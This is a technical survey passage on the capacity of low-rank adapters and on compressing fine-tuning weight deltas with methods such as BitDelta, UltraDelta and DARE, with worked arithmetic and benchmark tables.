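According to Thinking Machines Lab, low-rank adapters fall behind full fine-tuning when they run out of capacity. Its estimate of that capacity relies on Allen-Zhu and Li (2024). In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained models on synthetic facts, each a triple such as a country, the word "capital" and a city. Because they generated the facts, they knew exactly how many bits the facts contained. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter, even with every weight rounded to 8 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this estimate alongside a later one of about 3.6 bits. If these estimates apply to adapters, an adapter stored at 16 bits per parameter has a file several times larger than the knowledge it can hold. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments measured whole models.

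Log loss measures the information in the training data, because an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, for example 1 bit if p is one half and 3 bits if p is one eighth. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the base model and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it. They repeat this for each later batch, using the improved model. In total, the sender transmits a number of bits equal to the total loss over the first pass. This is an upper bound on the information needed to memorise the dataset, given the base model. For typical language model data, it is about 1 bit per token.

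The two estimates together give a rule of thumb. An adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million numbers per unit of rank. At 2 bits per number, each unit of rank could memorise about 6 million tokens, so a dataset of 60 million tokens would need rank 10.

The rule overstates how much capacity useful learning requires. One solution to a problem may begin with "First, we find" and another with "Let's start by finding". Predicting or memorising this choice takes bits, but a model doesn't need to remember it to solve new problems. Log loss includes such arbitrary choices along with everything worth learning. Thinking Machines Lab says measuring how much capacity supervised learning really needs is still an open question.

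The figure of 2 bits per parameter can also lead to an error in the opposite direction, because it describes what a model has absorbed after very long training. In a single pass, an adapter may absorb much less, and so fall behind full fine-tuning before it reaches that capacity.

A shortage of capacity is unlikely to be the whole reason low-rank adapters trailed full fine-tuning in Biderman and colleagues' results. For Llama 2-7B, each unit of rank on all the main matrices takes about 2.5 million numbers, so a rank-64 adapter has 160 million and could hold roughly 320 million bits. That is more than four times what the 73 million tokens of code instructions should contain, yet the adapter still trailed full fine-tuning by 8 points. Higher-rank adapters also scored better from the first pass through the data, when even the smaller ones should have had capacity left. The training dynamics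 of the adapter's two factors may explain part of the gap.

In continued pretraining, the dataset contained roughly 20 billion bits, of which a rank-256 adapter could hold about 1.3 billion. Full fine-tuning kept improving even though it could not have memorised the dataset either. At 2 bits per weight, the entire 7-billion-weight model could hold only 14 billion bits, and pretraining had already used some of that capacity.

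In reinforcement learning, where a reward carries far less information than a worked answer, Thinking Machines Lab matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

### Equal scores, different weights

Two models can have the same test score and still differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such differences by computing the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. They compared each of the ten leading singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the base matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They called a fine-tuned vector an intruder dimension if its highest similarity to any base vector was below a chosen threshold.

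A vector can be nearly orthogonal to every singular vector of the base matrix, even though those singular vectors together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector that has equal components along all of them has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

The models included the Llama 2-7B checkpoints that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. Adapters with ranks up to 256 introduced intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics produced none, so by this measure it looked much like full fine-tuning.

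To test whether intruders are harmful, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the leading intruder in each matrix after training. In one Llama 2-7B model with a rank-256 adapter for mathematics, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting. When they instead shrank ordinary singular vectors of similar strength, forgetting increased. So the intruders cause some of the forgetting, and keeping them at full strength improves task accuracy very little.

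Intruders help explain why some adapters forget more than others, but they can't explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, since LoRA usually forgets less. With RoBERTa-Base on an inference task, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 across learning rates and training times, and at high learning rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new adapter for the next. The intruders accumulated, and all the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned model did.

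### A threshold for intruders

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* didn't predict which layers would acquire intruders. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derive a prediction from the base weights, using the mathematics of large matrices with a small addition. Suppose the update is a single outer product of strength θ, pointing in a direction unrelated to the singular vectors of W. If θ is small, the update disappears among the existing singular values. Above a critical strength θ*, a new singular value emerges at the top of the spectrum, with a new direction attached to it. For a square matrix with singular values σ₁ to σₚ, the critical strength satisfies

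1/θ* = (1/p) Σ z / (z² − σᵢ²)

with z slightly larger than σ₁. (Other shapes need an extra term.) For a large matrix of independent random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, θ* is 1. An update half as strong as the leading direction of W is then enough to create an intruder, because W also stretches vectors in the direction of the update and adds to its effect.

Xie and Alanwar tested this on 18 adapters for seven base models. They multiplied each adapter by 25 factors spanning a hundredfold range and noted the first factor at which an intruder appeared in each matrix. The prediction was within a factor of two of the observed value in 82% of the 9,840 scans.

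That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because assigning every matrix the median threshold of its own adapter does equally well (83%), although finding the median requires running the scans. A cruder rule, in which an intruder appears once the update is stronger than σ₁, was less accurate (71%) but ranked the matrices slightly better (rank correlation 0.72 versus 0.66). A refined version of the formula, which averages two ways of deciding where the spectrum ends, reached 98%. Xie and Alanwar chose it after seeing their own results, but it then reached 99.7% on six adapters that other people had trained. Trained adapters produced intruders at lower strengths than the formula predicts for random directions, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

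Whether intruders appear also depends on the base model. With the same training recipe at rank 256, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B acquired intruders, while none in OLMo-2-7B did. The Mistral model lost 9 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Halving the learning rate reduced the share of matrices above the intruder threshold to 27% and removed about three quarters of the forgetting, without lowering the GSM8K score. Intruders are therefore a sign that an update is too strong for its base model, not an inevitable result of limiting the rank.

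Xie and Alanwar also suggest that full fine-tuning has so few because it spreads its update over many directions, which leaves each one weak. On the same data, its updates to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions, and the strongest new direction was more than 100 times too weak to cross the threshold. Spreading can explain only part of this shortfall, because an update spread over 385 directions has a leading direction at most about 20 times (the square root of 385) weaker than that of a single-direction update of the same total size. The fully fine-tuned update must also have been smaller overall, or have lain largely along directions already prominent in W.

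### Why full fine-tuning doesn't find the low-rank solution

Full fine-tuning uses hundreds or thousands of directions, which seems odd if a rank-16 adapter can do the job. At eight points during continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues counted the singular directions needed to reach 90% of the delta's squared Frobenius norm. After 0.25 billion tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank. It rose during training and was higher in the MLP than in attention. In one attention matrix they examined closely, the count was about half of the 4,096 directions.

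Biderman and colleagues point out that a low-rank solution may still exist, even though such a count shows that full fine-tuning doesn't usually find one. Suppose training has to change a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W so that its output for a single input x is y instead of Wx. The rank-1 update (y − Wx)xᵀ/(xᵀx) is enough. Adding any matrix that maps x to zero leaves that output unchanged, and such a matrix can have a rank of up to 4,095. All of these updates fit the training data equally well, so the training error gives no reason to prefer the rank-1 update.

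Plain gradient descent would find the rank-1 update in this example, because the gradient for a single input is an outer product. In real training, every token in a batch contributes its own outer product, including whatever is specific to that token, and the sum over thousands of tokens can have full rank. Many of the resulting directions hardly affect the loss, so training does little to reverse changes along them.

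Adam adds more. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so that weights with tiny gradients move about as far as the rest. At the very first step, the division leaves only the sign of each gradient. This can raise the rank enormously, as in a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + ½:

```
gradient (rank 2)             signs (rank 3)

0.5   −0.5   −1.5             +1   −1   −1
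1.5    0.5   −0.5             +1   +1   −1
2.5    1.5    0.5             +1   +1   +1
```

At 4,096 × 4,096, the same pattern still has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has rank 4,096. LoRA training normally uses Adam too, but Adam then updates A and B separately, and their product always has rank at most r.

A full fine-tuning update can therefore have a high rank even when the task doesn't require it. Biderman and colleagues found that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives a spectrum much like that of full fine-tuning. This also fits Gröger and colleagues' experiments, in which rank-8 adapters did about as well as unrestricted updates.

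The account is less certain for the runs in which Biderman and colleagues measured the rank, which were continued pretraining on code. No adapter they tried matched full fine-tuning there, so some of the extra directions may have been useful. They didn't repeat the measurement for instruction tuning, where the rank-256 adapter did match full fine-tuning.

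## Can each weight change be reduced to its sign?

Full fine-tuning spreads its update over so many directions that a low-rank copy of the finished delta loses much of it. Liu and colleagues took another route with their method, BitDelta. They kept something for every weight, but only whether it went up or down. For each weight matrix, BitDelta replaces the delta with

Δ̂ = α · Sign(Δ)

Sign(Δ) is +1 where fine-tuning increased the weight and −1 where it decreased the weight or left it unchanged, and α is a single positive number for the whole matrix.

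Every rebuilt change is then +α or −α, and its squared error is (|Δᵢⱼ| − α)². The summed error is smallest when α is the mean of |Δᵢⱼ|, because its derivative with respect to α, −2 Σ(|Δᵢⱼ| − α), is zero there. If four weights change by 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.6, α is 0.3 and the rebuilt changes are 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3. The squared errors add up to 0.14, or 28% of the original squared length of 0.50.

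This choice of α brings the weights as close as possible, but users care about the model's output. A second stage therefore freezes the signs and tunes only the scales by distillation, which trains the compressed model to give each possible next token nearly the same score as the fine-tuned model does. Liu and colleagues used 800 passages of 128 tokens from C4, a collection of general web text, and needed about ten minutes for a 70-billion-weight model. BitDelta compresses 224 matrices in Llama 2-7B, so this stage sets 224 numbers, or 3,584 bits at 16 bits each.

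### Scores before and after tuning the scales

Liu and colleagues tested 17 fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Mistral and MPT families. They concentrated on tests that base models find hard: GSM8K, TruthfulQA (which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10). On easier tests, a compressed model can score well simply because its base model does. These are some of the results, in percent:

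| Fine-tuned model and test | Base model | Fine-tuned | Signs, mean scale | Signs, tuned scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 45.0 |
| Llama 2-7B Chat, GSM8K | 13.6 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2-70B Chat, TruthfulQA | 44.8 | 52.8 | 41.6 | 51.4 |
| WizardLM-13B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, GSM8K | 37.8 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
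| OpenChat 3.5, GSM8K | 37.8 | 68.8 | 57.8 | 57.7 |

With the mean as the scale, the largest Llama model did worse on TruthfulQA than its base model, but tuning the scales recovered most of the loss. Fine-tuning had made the Mistral model worse at mathematics, and the tuned scales reproduced this decline along with the other effects of fine-tuning.

MT-Bench shows a similar recovery. Llama 2-7B Chat scored 6.56 before compression, 6.31 with mean scales and 6.47 with tuned scales. In one task, the model had to write a casual slogan of fewer than ten words. Zephyr-7B with mean scales wrote a long, formal sentence, while the version with tuned scales wrote a catchy slogan that was slightly too long.

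For most models, the final scores on TruthfulQA and GSM8K fit Liu and colleagues' description of being within one or two points of the fine-tuned model, but OpenChat 3.5 lost 11 points on GSM8K and kept only 64% of the gain from fine-tuning. Finer scales may help a little. *BitDelta* uses one scale per matrix, while *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* uses one for each row or column, which adds less than 1% to the storage. In three comparisons, the finer scales changed the average score over five benchmarks by +0.28, +0.66 and −0.06 points. The finer version scored higher than the uncompressed model all three times, so these benchmarks are probably too coarse to rank the methods.

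Liu and colleagues also compared the signs with a low-rank approximation of the same delta. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a rank-128 approximation at 16 bits per number takes exactly as much space as one bit per weight. Before either approximation was tuned, the low-rank version of Llama 2-7B Chat scored 43.9% on TruthfulQA, against 41.1% for the signs, and 17.8% on GSM8K, against 18.3%. The signs had a clear lead only on MT-Bench (6.31 against 5.68).

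Distillation then lowered the low-rank version's GSM8K score to 11.8%, below the base model's. Overfitting may explain part of the final gap between the two methods, because distillation could adjust all of the roughly 320 million entries in the low-rank factors using only 100,000 tokens of web text.

### How far the signs are from the true delta

Suppose the changes in a matrix follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Their mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The cosine similarity between the delta and its signs is the mean absolute change divided by the root mean square change, so it is also about 0.80. With the best α, the error as a share of the delta's squared length is one minus the square of the cosine:

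1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36

The compressed delta therefore points about 37 degrees away from the true one. Under a Laplace distribution, which has more very large and very small changes, the cosine falls to 0.71 and the error rises to 50%. The error would be zero if all changes had the same size.

An error of 36% is fairly close to 25%, the theoretical minimum for storing independent normal numbers at one bit each. A low-rank approximation does much worse on a matrix of such numbers, because the matrix has no dominant directions. If the matrix is 4096 × 4096, a rank-128 approximation keeps at most about 12.5% of its squared length, while the signs keep 64%. Real deltas have some dominant directions, which may be why the low-rank version of Llama 2-7B Chat did as well as it did.

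### Why behaviour can survive the error

Each output of a matrix is a sum over thousands of weights, so small consistent effects add up and random errors largely cancel. Suppose one row of a matrix has 4,096 weights and receives an input of 4,096 numbers, each +1 or −1. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of an input to the row, so training on similar inputs pushes the weights slightly in the direction of this input's signs. Suppose the weight changes, each multiplied by the matching input number, have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1.

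Only about 60% of the changes then have the same sign as the input. The true changes still add about 0.25 × 4,096 = 1,024 to the output. The sign version adds about 665, give or take 50 by chance, so the output moves in the right direction but only about two thirds as far as it should.

For normally distributed changes, the best-fitting sign version equals 0.64 times the true delta plus a part at right angles to it, so the same shrinkage appears geometrically. Multiplying α by 1.57 would restore the delta's full strength but raise the error in the weights from 36% to 57%. Distillation can find a different balance between strength and error for each matrix.

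Real errors need not be random, so they may not cancel as well. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) analyses this using gradients. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the model's loss changes as that weight changes. The change in loss from compression is approximately the sum of each weight's error times its average gradient along the path from the fine-tuned to the compressed weights. If the errors are unrelated to the gradients, the positive and negative terms cancel. BitDelta doesn't guarantee this, and Tang and colleagues measured a positive sum on GSM8K, which is consistent with the lower score there.

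They also deliberately broke the cancellation by halving some of the changes and enlarging the others to compensate. The model scored 76.35% on GSM8K when they chose which changes to halve at random, and 74.15% when they halved all the negative changes. It scored zero when they halved the changes whose product with the gradient was negative. The size of an error in the weights is therefore a poor predictor of how much it harms the model's performance.

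Individual signs matter less than BitDelta's design suggests. Tang and colleagues reversed a random share of the changes and enlarged the rest. The models performed about as well as before, as long as only a small share was reversed and the reversal was weak.

### What the magnitudes add

Tang and colleagues then varied the parts of BitDelta separately, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Scores on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the programming test HumanEval fell steeply when they moved the scale away from the mean absolute change. The best scale was close to that mean, so the full-strength correction of 1.57 would have been too large for this model.

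Next they kept the true signs but drew each magnitude at random from a normal or uniform distribution around the mean. The model did about as well as it had with a single magnitude, even though the random magnitudes put the weights further from their true values. The overall size of the update evidently mattered more than which weights had changed most.

Tang and colleagues found that keeping more information about the magnitudes helped. They sorted the changes by size into equal blocks and gave every change in a block the block's average magnitude. Scores rose with the number of blocks, and with 16 blocks they exceeded those of the original fine-tuned model. Recording which of the 16 blocks a weight belongs to takes 4 bits, in addition to the bit for its sign.

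Liu and colleagues found less benefit from extra bits on Vicuna-7B. They applied BitDelta repeatedly, each time to the error left by the previous round, so every round added one bit per weight. For normally distributed changes, a second round would cut the error from 36% to about 13% of the changes' squared length. Yet the extra rounds barely changed the TruthfulQA score. Vicuna scored 50.36% and its base model 38.96%. One bit gave 49.97%, which recovered 97% of the gain from fine-tuning, while two bits gave 49.69% and eight gave 50.15%.

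### One bit per weight is seven billion bits

The "one bit" in the title *BitDelta: Your Fine-Tune May Only Be Worth One Bit* means one bit per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the signs take 7 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.9 GB. The file for Llama 2-7B is larger, at 1.24 GB, because Liu and colleagues left the tables that convert between tokens and vectors uncompressed. These tables make up a smaller share of larger models, so the compression factor grows from 10.9 at 7 billion weights to 15.4 at 70 billion.

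Even one bit per weight can be far more than an update needs. Liu and colleagues also applied BitDelta to a rank-16 LoRA update of Llama 2-7B, and the scores hardly changed. But for a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the signs take 16.8 million bits, eight times as many as the adapter's two factors. The factors take 2.1 million bits at 16 bits per number, and they reproduce the update without the error introduced by reducing each weight change to its sign.

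### Where one bit is too few

*D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that one-bit compression fails on models with much heavier fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of 100,000 to 14 million mathematics examples. As the dataset grew, the mean absolute weight change rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and existing compression methods performed worse.

They also tested models that had learned from the worked answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Their own method first applies BitDelta's signs with the mean scale. It then takes the singular value decomposition of the remaining error and stores the leading directions, at a total cost of 2 bits per weight. The tests below include MATH, a set of competition problems, and AIME 2024, a harder competition. Scores are in percent:

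| Fine-tuned model and test | Base model | Fine-tuned | BitDelta (1 bit) | Signs plus low rank (2 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, GSM8K | 5.5 | 88.9 | 39.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1 answers, MATH | 62.4 | 92.7 | 22.8 | 92.5 |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1 answers, AIME 2024 | 8.3 | 67.5 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1 answers, AIME 2024 | 0 | 44.2 | 0.8 | 23.8 |

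Li, Song and colleagues attribute the failures to the size of the changes, since larger changes leave a larger absolute error. Doubling every change doubles both the error and the update, so the error stays the same share of the update but grows relative to the base weights. At some point it may start to damage abilities that the base model already had, which would explain why BitDelta left the Qwen model far below its own base model on MATH. Reasoning models also write very long answers, so a small error in the weights has many chances to cause a mistake.

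Across five fine-tuned models, using signs alone lost 56% of the gain from fine-tuning, and using a low-rank approximation with 2 bits per weight lost 36%. Combining the two lost only 6%, also at 2 bits per weight. If the error left by the signs had no structure, the low-rank approximation would have captured little of it, so the signs must miss some structured part of the update. The combined method still lost more of the gain on harder problems, and the Llama model trained on R1 answers kept only about half of its gain on AIME.

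For Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, compressing a full update also worked better than limiting its rank from the start. A LoRA adapter about the same size as the 2-bit delta scored 74.4% on GSM8K, 10 points below the compressed model. But Li, Song and colleagues give only one learning rate for the adapter, so a better-tuned adapter might have come closer.

Another remedy is to distribute the bits unevenly. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization*, compress the singular vectors of the delta instead of its entries. They show that the error from rounding a right singular vector is multiplied by the square of its singular value, so a direction with ten times the singular value contributes a hundred times the error if both are rounded equally coarsely. Their method computes how many bits each direction should get within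 a fixed budget. With a 7-billion-weight model, it outperformed Delta-CoMe by 22.3% on AIME 2024. Delta-CoMe is an earlier method that allocates bits by a rule of thumb. The advantage was greatest for large deltas.

### Below one bit per weight

A sign takes one bit, so a method that uses less than one bit per weight has to leave some weights out. UltraDelta, the method in *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025), rounds the changes to 16 levels (4 bits each) and deletes most of them at random, deleting fewer in layers where the changes vary more. It then enlarges the remaining changes to compensate for the deleted ones. When the changes are large, it enlarges them somewhat less, because full compensation makes the output unstable.

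For 7-billion-weight models, UltraDelta deletes 95% of the weight changes and stores the rest at 4 bits each. This averages 0.2 bits per weight, one eightieth of the original 16, or about 175 MB for the whole model. That figure leaves out the positions of the remaining changes. Listing them efficiently would take another 0.29 bits per weight and reduce the compression from 80-fold to about 33-fold. A random seed could replace the list if every change in a layer is equally likely to be kept, whatever its value, as the method's formula implies.

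The reported scores are surprisingly good:

| Fine-tuned model and test | Compression | Fine-tuned | BitDelta (16-fold) | UltraDelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 80-fold | 41.6 | 36.5 | 38.8 |
| WizardCoder-7B, HumanEval | 80-fold | 49.4 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2-7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 80-fold | 45.2 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| T5-base, average of 8 language tasks | 800-fold | 86.4 | 84.7 | 86.7 |
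| RoBERTa-Base, average of 8 language tasks | 80-fold | 85.6 | 80.2 | 84.5 |

*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* suggests that compression can reduce overfitting, which would explain why some models improved. But the gain on HumanEval is only four of its 164 problems. WizardMath lost nearly 3 points, a loss hidden by the average over the three 7-billion-weight models. All three are early fine-tunes of Llama 2 or Code Llama, so these results don't show whether 0.2 bits per weight would be enough for the reasoning models on which one bit failed.

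Averages hide larger losses on individual tasks elsewhere too. RoBERTa-Base fell from 91.4% to 85.8% on QQP, a dataset of question pairs. BEiT-3, a model for images and text, fell from 83.5% to 75.7% on questions about images, even at 40-fold compression. The paper's explanation is that some deltas contain less redundancy than others.

The widest test covered 30 image classifiers and used only the rounding and deletion steps. Deleting 90% of the changes and rounding the rest to 4 bits lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to 86.4%. Accuracy barely fell on flower recognition but dropped from 87.9% to 29.1% on Food-101, a set of food photographs. Deletion alone lowered the average only to 92.5%, so rounding caused most of the loss for these classifiers.

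## Why can most weight changes be deleted?

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which deletes most weight changes entirely, whereas BitDelta keeps one bit for each. DARE sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p and multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, it deletes about nine in ten changes at random and makes the rest ten times as large. The method needs no data or further training.

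Take the weight changes 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.6 with p = 0.5. If chance removes the middle two, the new changes are 0.6, 0, 0 and −1.2. Over many random deletions, a change δ averages

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

The average output of the matrix therefore stays the same too. Yu and colleagues give this as the reason why DARE works. But anyone who compresses a model deletes only once, so it also matters how far a single deletion lands from the average. The new value's square averages (1 − p) × δ²/(1 − p)² = δ²/(1 − p), and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

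δ²/(1 − p) − δ² = δ² × p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the variance is δ². In the example, the squared errors add up to 0.50, which equals the squared length of the original delta. The variance rises to 9δ² at p = 0.9 and 99δ² at p = 0.99.

### A large error in the weights, a small one in the output

When DARE deletes 90% of the delta's entries, the expected squared error is nine times the delta's squared length, or nine times the error from deleting the whole delta. The fine-tuned model is therefore about three times as far from its DARE version as from the base model. The new delta points about 72 degrees away from the original, compared with about 37 degrees when only the signs of normally distributed changes are kept.

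As with BitDelta, the scores survive because the random errors largely cancel in each output sum. In the earlier example of a row of 4,096 weights, the changes multiplied by their inputs had a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1. Their squares add up to about 4,096 × (0.25² + 1²) = 4,352, and the variance of the output is p/(1 − p) times that sum:

| Treatment of the delta | Average effect on the output | Typical random error | Squared error in the weights (delta = 1) |
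|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% deleted, rest rescaled | 1,024 | 198 | 9 |
| 90% deleted, rest left alone | 102 | 20 | 0.9 |
| 99% deleted, rest rescaled | 1,024 | 656 | 99 |

Rescaling makes the error in the weights ten times larger but restores the effect on the output. Yu and colleagues saw the same thing in WizardMath-7B. When they deleted 90% of the changes and rescaled the rest, the vectors inside the model had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals at every layer. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68.

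The cancellation helps only where many small changes push an output the same way. If the products in the example averaged zero, the true effect would typically be about 64 and the error after 90% deletion about 192. For inputs like these, DARE adds noise that is harmless only if it is small compared with the base weights' contribution, so the method should work best on small deltas.

### How much deletion models tolerate

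Yu and colleagues deleted from 10% to 90% of the weight changes, in steps of ten percentage points, and then 99%. Their models included the Wizard family, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on eight language tasks. Most models lost little performance at 90%. At 99%, WizardMath-70B still did well on GSM8K, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed.

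Cancellation partly explains this advantage of larger models, because the relative error of a sum falls in proportion to one over the square root of its length. But layer width increases only from 5,120 in Llama 2-13B to 8,192 in Llama 2-70B, which cuts the relative error by about a fifth. Going from 90% to 99% deletion more than triples it. Something else must also help the largest model, perhaps a smaller delta relative to its weights.

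Larger models don't always tolerate deletion better. WizardLM-70B, a model trained to follow instructions, did much worse on AlpacaEval with 90% of its weight changes deleted. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that following instructions requires more weight changes and that these depend on one another.

In most of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, deleting changes at random worked better than keeping the largest ones, especially at high deletion rates. If changes follow a normal distribution, the largest 30% account for about 78% of the delta's squared length, but the largest 1% account for only about 8%, so keeping only those loses most of the update. Rescaling the remaining changes doesn't fix this, because multiplying the largest 30% by 1/0.3 would make the update about 2.6 times too strong. When Yu and colleagues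 tried this on a 7-billion-weight model, the GSM8K score dropped from 46.7% to 0.4%.

They also used DARE to merge models by adding their deltas. At 90% deletion, two deltas both keep a given weight only 1% of the time, so they should seldom interfere. The benefit was uneven. Adding the deltas of WizardLM-13B and WizardMath-13B gave 66.3% on GSM8K with or without deletion. When the merge included a third model, which was trained on code, deletion raised HumanEval from 18.3% to 23.2% but lowered GSM8K from 58.5% to 56.5%.

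### Deleting weights instead of changes

Deleting the fine-tuned weights themselves gives very different results. Removing 10% of them lowered WizardMath-13B from 64.2% to 0.4% on GSM8K, and WizardLM-13B from 67.2% to 8.6% on AlpacaEval. Yu and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is in the base model and that supervised fine-tuning unlocks abilities instead of introducing them.

A simpler explanation for the collapse is that weights are much larger than weight changes. Deleting a tenth of all weights creates an error about a third as long as the whole weight vector, with or without rescaling. If the delta is 1% as long as the weights, deleting 90% of it creates an error only 3% as long as the weights. The model with a tenth of its weights deleted would therefore collapse whether the changes had added an ability or unlocked one.

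### Where deletion fails

Yu and colleagues also found the clearest failure. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from a version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on code for another 500 billion tokens. Most of WizardCoder's weights differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Deleting just 10% of the changes from Llama 2 lowers the HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero. The fine-tuned model is the same in both comparisons, so only the base model and the resulting size of the changes differ. Their rule of thumb is that DARE should work when changes stay within about 0.002.

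Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, turned this into a bound on the error of a single output. Let cⱼ be the change to weight j multiplied by its input. For p above one half, the error stays, with probability at least 1 − γ, below

√(2 ln(2/γ)) × √(p/(1 − p)) × √(Σ cⱼ²)

The last two factors are the standard deviation from the table above, so the error stays within about 2.7 standard deviations 95% of the time. For the row of 4,096 weights, this bound is about 540 after 90% deletion and about 1,780 after 99%, which is more than the entire effect of fine-tuning. The bound grows with the deletion rate and the size of the changes, and DARE fails when these are large.

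One remedy is to rescale less. Multiplying by 1/q, with q larger than 1 − p, makes the average effect too weak but also shrinks the noise. In the row example at 99% deletion, a factor of 71 instead of 100 gives the smallest expected squared error, and the typical error falls from 656 to about 553. Deng and colleagues choose q either by testing on labelled examples or by comparing the outputs of the original and compressed models on a single batch of unlabelled text. For BERT at 99% deletion, the best factors were about 56 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 30 on SST-2, a test of sentiment. These are GSM8K scores, in percent, with q chosen on labelled examples:

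| Fine-tuned model | No deletion | 95%, standard factor | 95%, tuned factor | 99%, standard factor | 99%, tuned factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel-7B | 58.3 | 37.3 | 47.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.5 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 0 | 34.9 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.9 | 47.1 | 49.8 | 0 | 35.6 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.0 | 0 | 30.7 | 0 | 19.2 |

Tuning the factor rescues models that had failed completely, but at 99% deletion they keep only a third to two thirds of their scores.

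The other remedy acts during fine-tuning. Training programs often pull every weight slightly towards zero. Deng and colleagues instead pull each weight towards its base value, which keeps the delta small. After 99% deletion with the standard factor, BERT scored 88.2% on SST-2 when fine-tuned this way, compared with 51.0%, about the level of guessing, when fine-tuned ordinarily. Before any deletion, the restriction lowered BERT's score on SST-2 by 0.3 points and RoBERTa's score on CoLA by 2.8 points.

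When the delta is large and retraining is impossible, it is worth choosing which changes to delete rather than deleting them at random. MetaMath-llema-7B, fine-tuned on a large body of mathematics, has a mean absolute change of 0.017. Deleting a random 10% of its changes lowered its GSM8K score from 64.5% to 51%, and deleting a random 30% lowered it to zero. Deleting the 30% that mattered least, judged by the size of each change multiplied by the strength of its inputs, left the score at 62.5%, but deleting 60% by the same method lowered it to 32.5%.

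Deletion also works poorly on LoRA adapters. When Deng and colleagues deleted 90% of the numbers in BERT adapters, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.3% to 48.1% with the standard rescaling factor, though a tuned factor raised it to 90.3%. Each output of an adapter's second matrix is a sum of only as many terms as the adapter's rank, which is probably too few for random errors to cancel.

### Counting the bits that remain

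DARE deletes changes whatever their value, so a seed can replace the list of positions and only the surviving values take up space. For 7 billion weights at 16 bits per value:

| Changes deleted | Bits left | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 16 |
| 90% | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 |
| 99% | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 0.16 |

At 90% deletion, DARE needs more space than the signs of all the changes. At 99% it needs 140 megabytes, about a sixth of the space the signs take, but all the 7-billion-weight models in Deng and colleagues' test scored zero at that rate with the standard method. WizardMath-70B still worked after 99% deletion, but its remaining changes take ten times as many bits as those of a 7-billion-weight model.

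A file that lists the positions of the kept changes is larger. For BERT, Deng and colleagues report that deleting 99% of the changes shrinks the delta from 417.7 to 11.4 megabytes, but the remaining 1% of the values would take only 4.2 megabytes without their positions. Methods that choose changes by importance can't regenerate the positions from a seed. If they keep half the changes, the positions alone can take up to one bit per weight, as much as BitDelta uses to store the signs.

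### Updates that are sparse as trained

The fact that most weight changes can be deleted does not show which weights fine-tuning needed to change. Almost any random tenth of the delta is enough, so two random tenths with no weights in common would usually both work. Reinforcement learning produces a different kind of sparsity, in which training itself leaves most stored weights unchanged.

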